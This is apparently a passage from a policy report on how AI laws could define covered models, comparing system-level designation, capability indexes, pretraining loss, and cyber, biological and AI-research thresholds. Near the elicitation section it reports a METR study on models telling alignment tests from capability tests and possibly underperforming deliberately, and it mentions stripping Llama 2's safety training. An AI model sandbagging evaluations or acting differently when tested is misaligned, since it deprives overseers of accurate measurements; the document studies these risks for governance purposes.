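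De Mooy would extend designation to the whole system. Officials would assess how its software coordinates the models, what tools and data they can access, and how one component's failure could spread to others. Whoever assembles and deploys the system would be accountable for it, along with the developers of the models.

A law based on this idea would have to define where a system ends. If the firm's planner consults a search engine or another company's agent, the system could extend across much of the internet. One workable boundary would include only the components that a single operator configures and gives permissions to, and treat everything else as an outside service.

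The definition would also need a measure, so officials would have to test what the system can do with its actual tools and a stated budget for running it. Adding up training compute wouldn't work, because three mediocre models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations each would total 1.2 × 10^26 and cross the American threshold. The total would also miss any capability gained by running a thousand cooperating copies of one strong model, since copying adds no training compute. Officials would need a rule for when to test again, because operators can add a tool in an afternoon. Gaining the power to run code on outside networks could trigger a new test, while a change to the wording of instructions might not.

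The greatest difficulty is the number of systems, since any business that connects a chatbot to its customer records has built one. A law could cover only systems that contain at least one covered model, but it would then miss dangerous combinations of cheaper models. It could instead cover any system with certain powers, such as acting on critical infrastructure without human approval. That comes closer to De Mooy's concern, but the law would then apply to operators who have never had to think about frontier AI law.

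De Mooy accepts that the federal review doesn't have to solve all this now, and asks only that it acknowledge the problem. In the meantime, testers can give each model the tools and helper models that a skilled user would probably give it. This would reveal some of the danger without requiring a legal definition of a system, though it would miss combinations the testers didn't think of.

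## Measuring general capability: benchmarks, indexes and pretraining loss

A government can also define covered models by their capability, regardless of training cost or developer. It can compare a model with the best models at the time, or set a fixed score on an index of general ability. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text.

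### Models near the best of their day

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If officials read this strictly, it covers only the leading model and any that equal it. The Frontier Model Forum's looser rule covers any model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a similar rule for deciding which AI should face audits, covering models and systems at most a year behind the best across a wide range of general benchmarks. The paper argues for measuring capability rather than compute or spending because capability is closer to the risk, but acknowledges that companies can more easily predict whether a rule based on inputs will apply to them.

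Epoch AI publishes an index that gives each model one score for general ability. Its scores for the end of 2025 show how many models different rules would have covered:

| Rule | Lowest qualifying score | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best model (the EU's definition, read strictly) | 154.0 | 1 |
| Outperform every other model at least a year old (Frontier Model Forum) | 142.3 | 26 |
| Match the original GPT-4 of March 2023 (an invented fixed threshold) | 125.8 | 76 |

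The moving threshold keeps the group smaller than a fixed one would, but 26 models is still a lot. They came from seven companies and included GPT-5 mini and three releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 qualified by scoring 0.02 points higher than OpenAI's o1, although the error range on o1's score is about four points wide.

A model can also leave the group quickly. In June 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code, which scored 150.1, higher than every model that was at least a year old at the time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 Pro, with a score of 150.5, turned a year old on October 7. Kimi K2.7 Code therefore dropped off the frontier less than four months after its release, although the copies people had downloaded were unchanged.

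This matters more when the model is dangerous. Anthropic's Fable 5 led Epoch AI's index with 162.5 in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted it over its hacking skills. If a better model came into wide use in September 2026, Fable 5 would leave the frontier in September 2027, even though it would still have those skills. A rule could keep a model covered once it has qualified, but the number of covered models would then grow every year, as it does under a fixed score.

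The size of the group also depends on how fast models improve. Many models fit between today's best and the best of a year ago when scores rise quickly, but *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that very few remain in scope when scores stall. Under the Forum's wording, if the top score didn't rise for a year, only the best model would be covered, even if several others were almost as good.

### Turning test scores into an index

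All these rules need a way to rank models. One way is to use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. One of the best known, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on which random guessing earns 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. Such a benchmark is called saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

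A law that named a single benchmark would eventually depend on a saturated one. An index combines many benchmarks on one scale, so that harder tests can take over from old ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this with a method from human exams called item response theory. In an exam, the chance that a student answers a question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Epoch applies the same curve to a model's score on a whole benchmark. The formula, as given by Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, is

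score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. The score runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

An invented example shows how the index compares models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on test A, whose difficulty is set at 0. The old model's capability is then 0 too. A newer model scores 88% on test A, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the harder test B, which puts its capability one unit below test B's difficulty, so test B's difficulty is 3. The latest model takes only test B and scores 50%, so its capability is 3. The index therefore rates the latest model three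 units above the old one and predicts that it would score 95% on test A.

The result depends on α. If test B separated models twice as sharply (α = 2), a score of 27% would put the newer model only half a unit below test B's difficulty, so test B's difficulty and the latest model's capability would both be 2.5. In practice there are far more scores than unknowns, and the software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the scores.

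The units and zero point of Epoch's index are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then scores every other model relative to them. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 before Epoch changed the scale.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, describes the company's own version of the index. It combines internal and public benchmarks and can score a model that has results for only some of them. Outsiders can't rerun the internal tests. Epoch can only test models it can access, which is a problem for a rule that has to apply before release.

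An index score is also uncertain by several points. Epoch gives a range of 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. A legal threshold of 162 would cover Fable 5 and exempt GPT-5.5 Pro, although we can't tell from the data which is more capable. Scores also change when Epoch recalculates them, and another Epoch table lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. Legislators would have to name one version of the index in the law, or accept that a model near the threshold may become covered because someone has tested other models.

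The choice of benchmarks also affects how fast models appear to improve. When Epoch AI checked whether AI progress had sped up, three measures showed an acceleration but a fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, did not. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such limits. An index built mostly from tests like WeirdML would therefore show slower progress, and models would take longer to reach any fixed score on it.

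### The missing unit

Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a natural unit. If one person scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at maths, but calling that person 50% better makes no sense. An index has the same problem, though less obviously. The curve in the formula is a convention, and other curves fit the benchmark data about as well but give different distances between models.

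MMLU shows how much such an assumption can matter. With α set to 1 and a maximum score of 100%, the formula puts GPT-4.1 above GPT-4 by 0.37 units. If the 6.5% of questions with errors lower the maximum to 93.5%, the same two scores are 0.81 units apart, more than twice as far.

Benchmark designers also affect the scale. They build tests to distinguish between current models, and Lewis points out that a change in how they do this can look like a change in the speed of AI progress. If progress slowed but new tests separated models within narrower ranges of ability, index scores could keep rising in a straight line.

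How much these problems matter depends on the rule. A threshold only requires models to be ranked correctly, and Lewis accepts that most of these problems don't change the ranking. Epoch's scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple ranking. So "at least as capable as GPT-5" is a reasonably meaningful test. "Within ten points of the best model" is weaker, because ten points at the top of the scale may represent a much larger or smaller difference in ability than ten points in the middle. A rule that covers models up to a year behind avoids this problem by measuring the gap in time.

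However, officials can't tell from an index alone where danger begins. A score of 150 corresponds to a particular model's general ability and isn't tied to any specific kind of harm. Officials who chose 150 as a threshold would need separate evidence of what models at that level can do, such as tests of whether they can help with hacking or building biological weapons.

### The case for pretraining loss

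During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns probability p to the token that actually follows, its loss on that token is −ln(p). Developers average this loss over text that the model has not trained on. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

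*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. He proposed common limits on development, based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. These limits would be voluntary, but a law could also use perplexity to decide which models it covers.

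Pretraining loss has some advantages as a measure of general capability. It has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). It also reflects algorithmic efficiency, which compute thresholds miss. If two companies use the same amount of compute, the one with better methods will produce a model with lower loss. For this reason, a commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than compute alone.

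OpenAI's loss figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the data, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

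A loss threshold set 0.03 below the best current model's loss would have lasted 16 months at the earlier rate, but would last ten weeks at the later rate. A fixed loss threshold could therefore go out of date as quickly as a compute threshold, because many more models would soon cross it. But it would still cover a model that reached it with less compute and better methods.

Some of the acceleration may be a measurement artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, according to Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI says it used only a small amount of held-out text.

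### What loss leaves out

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December 2026. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, since it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning. The table gives the losses and Anthropic index scores reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, alongside Epoch's scores for the same models:

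| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. A rule covering every model with a loss below 0.89 would have included GPT-4.5 and excluded o3, the more capable of the two. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the industry measures progress, but Epoch's independent scores put the four models in the same order and differ from Anthropic's by little more than two points.

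Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data. Pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years later, while Epoch's index rose by 26 points. A loss threshold would have missed almost all of the progress from chatbots to systems that can do long tasks. Loss has become more informative since then, because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

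Kaplan also objects that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their users' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

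The last objection is stronger against a ban than against a definition. Few companies would redesign their training to avoid a threshold that only required them to publish a safety report, but many might do so if crossing it meant a pause of several months.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined a simple version of the proposal, under which companies would train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could cheat. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it would give that letter a probability of zero and −ln(0) is infinite. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they might struggle to tell whether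 a company was cheating if it changed how it splits text into tokens or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time, since either change could have a good technical reason.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train a suspicious model further to reveal any abilities the company has hidden. This would be much more intrusive than checking a company's revenue.

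Larsen and colleagues also worry about methods that companies discover during a pause but don't use. Someone could leak or steal them, and a company that left the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. They think reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal. They consider it incomplete and prefer other ways of slowing AI down, but expect it to buy time and give the industry a standard to improve.

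### Comparing losses between companies

Two companies can't compare their pretraining losses if each measures on its own text, because a codebase full of repetitive files is easier for any model to predict than one full of unusual algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and oaoage notes that readers can therefore compare the slopes of their curves but not the loss values.

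Loss per token is also hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has an average loss of 0.9 on each, for a total of 90. A second model uses longer tokens, splits the same passage into 80, and has an average loss of 1.1, for a total of 88. The second model predicted the passage slightly better, but its loss per token looks much worse. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the company's graph may not correct for this.

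Both problems have fairly simple solutions. A regulator could divide the total loss by the number of characters in the passage instead of the number of tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of text for testing every company's models. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would have an artificially low loss.

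### Scores that are too low

Scores on capability tests tend to be too low. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail a task it could complete because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it too little time. A rule based on these scores is therefore more likely to miss a capable model than to cover a weak one.

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, for instance by improving their prompts and giving the model better tools. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes two forecasts for each benchmark, one with little elicitation and one with a lot. It treats the low-elicitation forecast as a conservative estimate, because nobody has tuned the agent and the agent uses no extra computing while it works.

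Epoch lists the settings with its scores. The score for GPT-5.2 comes from its "xhigh" reasoning setting, and the score for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from a version with 32,000 tokens for thinking. A law that used such scores would have to specify a setting, and users could then run the model at a higher one.

A legal threshold also makes poor elicitation more tempting. Companies normally want high scores because high scores impress customers. But if a high score brings extra duties, a company that tests its own model has a reason to stop looking for better prompts while the score is still below the threshold. Outside testers don't have that incentive, but they usually have less time with the model and know less about how to get the most out of it.

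Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In November 2026, METR published a study in which AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often by noticing that a simulated environment looked fake or that a task was a trap. A model that recognised a capability test could deliberately underperform, perhaps because it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. METR found that models have some of the awareness needed to do this, but not that they do it.

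Pretraining loss is less vulnerable to both problems. Testers only have to run the model over a fixed text and record its predictions, so there are no prompts to improve and no fake environment for the model to detect. But the company can still manipulate the figure in the ways that Kaplan and Larsen and colleagues describe.

Saturation affects relative rules more than fixed thresholds. A fixed threshold at GPT-4's level could still use MMLU, because the test separates GPT-4 from much weaker models. A relative rule requires ranking the newest models, and good tests run out first for those. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

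### What a developer can know in advance

Capability scores and rankings have to wait for a finished model. Loss becomes available somewhat earlier, because a developer knows it at the end of pretraining, before most of the reinforcement learning. It can also forecast the figure before pretraining starts, because loss usually follows a regular curve as compute increases:

L = E + A / X^b

L is the loss and X is the training compute. E is the level the loss can't fall below, because some of any text is unpredictable. The developer estimates E, A and b from smaller training runs.

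Suppose that training runs of 10^24 and 10^25 operations end with losses of 0.90 and 0.82. If the floor is 0.50, the loss above the floor has fallen by a fifth, from 0.40 to 0.32. Another tenfold increase in compute should cut it by a fifth again, to 0.256, for a total loss of 0.756. Larsen and colleagues list the unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki himself raised, but the floor's exact value makes little difference when forecasting only one tenfold step ahead. With a floor of 0.60, the forecast would be 0.761.

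This works only while the company keeps using the same methods. An outsider who extended OpenAI's earlier trend from February 2026 would have expected loss to fall by about 0.017 over the next nine months, but on METR's fitted line it fell by about 0.117. OpenAI could have made a better forecast by repeating its small runs with the new methods, but a regulator would have needed access to those results to do the same.

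Forecasting what the model will be able to do is harder. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting AI agents' benchmark scores. Some predict a score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on human preferences between models' answers, and then use it to predict the score. The researchers backtested the methods by making forecasts from older data and comparing them with known results.

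A forecast based on loss alone leaves out whatever reinforcement learning will add. A prediction of o3's ability from GPT-4o's loss and score would have been 22 points too low on Anthropic's index. For comparison, Epoch puts the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points. A low forecast loss is therefore a good reason to expect a strong model, but a model with a mediocre forecast loss may still turn out to be strong.

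Kaplan would track loss together with the model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last three can be measured only once the model is finished, so a duty that begins before training must still depend on planned compute or on a loss forecast that only the developer can make.

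## Testing for specific dangers: cyber, biological and AI research thresholds

Risk-specific evaluations check whether a model can do one dangerous thing, such as break into a hospital's network, or help someone do it. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) consider these tests more accurate than training compute or general benchmarks, but also more expensive. They think the tests should largely decide which models go into the most restricted tier.

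### From a feared attack to a threshold

A threshold of this kind starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause the harm and how. For example, a criminal who already has access to one computer in a company might use a model to take over the rest of the network. Testers can't try this on a real company, so they need tasks that represent the attack.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide to industry practice, describes two kinds of task. A bottleneck assessment tests the model on a skill that experts say attackers need but lack. A threat simulation has the model attempt a long stretch of the attack. The guide also describes a less demanding check to run first, in which the developer compares the new model with an older one it has already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker on the relevant benchmarks, the developer can usually stop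 testing there.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used both kinds of task in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview. To test separate skills, AISI set capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

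A legal threshold also needs a pass mark, and AISI's results don't include one. A rule covering any model that finished the simulation at least once in ten attempts would include Mythos Preview. A rule requiring success in half the attempts would exempt the version AISI tested first, which finished three, but cover a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete. But with only ten attempts, luck could easily decide whether a model passes, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate of 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%.

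The success rate per attempt may also be the wrong measure, because an attacker with a 30% chance each time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Repeated attempts are less useful if the first failure alerts the victim's security team, but AISI's simulations did not test this because they had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

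Scores depend on elicitation too. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

Developers also want a safety margin, because a model might become dangerous between rounds of tests. The size of the margin depends on how fast models improve. AISI tracks improvement by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months.

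Suppose a developer tests its models every six months and considers a model dangerous once it can do eight-hour tasks. At the slower rate, the length of task its models can do grows 1.7-fold between tests, so the warning level should be 4.8 hours. At the faster rate, it grows 2.4-fold, so the warning level should be 3.3 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since improved faster than either trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more every time, so those tasks can no longer measure its limit.

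Anthropic's early safety policy included such a margin, a sixfold buffer for the growth of its models. In October 2024 it acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it couldn't predict one with confidence using its methods.

Finally, someone has to judge whether the evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, called Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that, based on early tests and expert opinion, the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work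 with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

OpenAI didn't claim that Astra had reached the threshold. A rule that applies unless the developer can rule out a dangerous ability covers more models than one that applies only after someone has proved the ability exists. The difference is large when the available tests are too easy. Beating every undefended network is little evidence of how a model would do against hardened ones, so whether the rule covers that model depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI was already cautious in late 2025, after its models' score on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% in August to 76% in November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), it then planned as if each new model could reach High, the level below Critical.

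A written test applies equally to competitors, which is an advantage over naming models individually. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the first version of Mythos Preview. A threshold at that level would have covered both companies' models, whereas the Commerce Department's June letter restricted only Anthropic's.

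### Biological weapons and the people who use the model

In the hacking tests, the model carries out the attack itself. With biological weapons, the main fear is that a model will help a person do what they otherwise couldn't, so testers measure how well people perform with its help. They give two groups of volunteers the same task, a safe stand-in for part of the work of making a weapon, but let only one group use the model. The model's "uplift" is how much it improves that group's performance.

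In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The plans scored 25% on average without the model and 63% with it. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached its threshold for help with such weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

It is hard to choose a pass mark for such a trial. The ratio of the aided group's score to the unaided group's is limited because scores can't exceed 100%. If the unaided group scores 25%, no model can show more than a fourfold improvement, and if it scores 50%, the limit is twofold. An easier task or better-educated volunteers would therefore make any model look less dangerous.

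The result also depends on which tools the unaided group may use. Suppose novices succeed at a task 10% of the time without AI, and three successive models raise this to 18%, 32% and 57%. A rule might compare each model with its predecessor and cover any model that doubles the success rate. It would cover none of the three, although the last makes success almost six times as likely as it was without AI. Comparing every model with a fixed past baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

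Even in a good trial, someone may produce an excellent plan but still be unable to carry it out in the laboratory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two biological thresholds. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A direct trial for the second threshold would be very difficult because, according to Anthropic's policy, there are only a few hundred such experts in the world.

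### How the thresholds are worded

The leading developers' safety frameworks specify which abilities would require stronger safeguards, but these thresholds don't determine which models SB 53 covers. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists four systemic risks that signatories must assess.

The table paraphrases the code and three company frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

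| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training; a higher level replaces the scarce experts needed for new weapons | High: meaningfully helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts make new ones, or does the whole job itself | Helps groups with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Makes attacks easier or worse; also covers nuclear and radiological weapons |
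| Hacking | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: as described above | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Enables large, sophisticated attacks |
| AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers and engineers, or doubles the rate of AI progress | High: as useful as giving each researcher a good mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automates AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates the work of any AI research team | No separate category |
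| Loss of control | Has the access and skill to commit sabotage with lasting consequences | Research topic without a threshold | Exploratory levels for the ability to undermine human control | People can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

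Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, the ability that led the US government to restrict its models. The company still tests its models for hacking ability and reports the results, and Fable has safeguards against hacking. But if a law had covered only models that crossed a threshold in their developer's own framework, Anthropic could have argued that Mythos's hacking skills were irrelevant.

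The EU's four risks are broad categories for developers to assess, and the code leaves each signatory to define measurable levels within them. Officials who wanted a common threshold would have to write one or compare companies' definitions. Those definitions differ even when they sound alike, and they use words that need interpretation, such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because their frameworks used subjective words without measurable conditions. The study graded written commitments, so a company could be more careful in practice than its score suggests.

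Companies can also change the wording quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In April it clarified that its AI research threshold meant doubling the rate of AI progress, because the earlier text could be read as doubling researchers' productivity. In May it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. These changes may have been improvements, but a law that relied on the company's own text would have changed each time.

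### Capability and risk

Most of these are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A risk threshold limits how likely and how large a harm may be, after accounting for safeguards. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, gives the example of a limit on how much an AI system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

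Suppose the yearly chance of a criminal cyberattack costing more than $1 billion is 1%, and releasing a model without safeguards would raise it to 3%. A risk threshold that allowed an increase of at most one percentage point would rule out the release. If safeguards prevented 80% of the additional attacks, the increase would be 0.4 points, and the developer could release the model. A capability threshold would treat the two releases alike, because the model's capabilities are the same in both.

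Fable and Mythos, which share an underlying model, are a real example of such a pair. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. The risk each product adds depends on how well Fable's safeguards work and how carefully Anthropic chooses Mythos's customers. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose what it called a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger hacking skills, and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. This margin applies to the safeguards, unlike the early-warning margin in the testing example.

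Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled, since people care about harm, but also much harder to evaluate reliably. Nobody has good data for the 1% and 3% in the example. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They see governments as the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level of risk.

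Some thresholds mix the two ideas. Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to additional expected harm, which depends on attackers and defences as well as on the model. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could cross that threshold without further training if the company gave it more responsibility.

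Defining covered models by capability has a practical advantage. If developers could take a model out of the law's scope by adding safeguards, which the EU doesn't allow, a single successful jailbreak could put it back in without anyone noticing. Risk is more useful for deciding what a covered developer must do, so Fable and Mythos could both be covered but have different conditions for access.

### Filtering the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro

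Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing cyberattack material from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement over that model. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among open-weight models on a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

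The filtering weakened one dangerous skill in a model that still ranked first in its group for general ability. A compute threshold would barely distinguish the filtered model from an unfiltered one, and a general index might not either. A hacking threshold of 85% would exempt the filtered model and cover the unfiltered one, which would give developers a reason to filter. It is less clear whether the filtered model deserves the exemption. It may be much safer if its extra failures are mainly on the hardest and most damaging attacks, but if they are scattered at random, an attacker can often just try again.

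Moonshot published the weights in November, so other people can train the model on the missing material. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. That model already had the knowledge, so the researchers only had to stop it from refusing requests. Adding missing knowledge probably takes more data and money, but the 81% applies only to the model as Moonshot released it.

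Toh and Jain would test whether an open-weight model's safeguards survive deliberate retraining. A legal test could check filtering the same way, by measuring hacking ability again after a fixed amount of fine-tuning on publicly available material. Officials would also have to prevent developers from filtering out only what the test measures. Keeping the test's tasks secret makes such narrow filtering harder, and the US government has classified its own cyber benchmark.

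### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- The company must "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI.
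- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a company's computing and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, for a combined gain of ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

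In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming very difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research. It objected, among other things, that a survey on how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

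In August, Anthropic reported that AI progress was accelerating by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which concerns speed rather than risk. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

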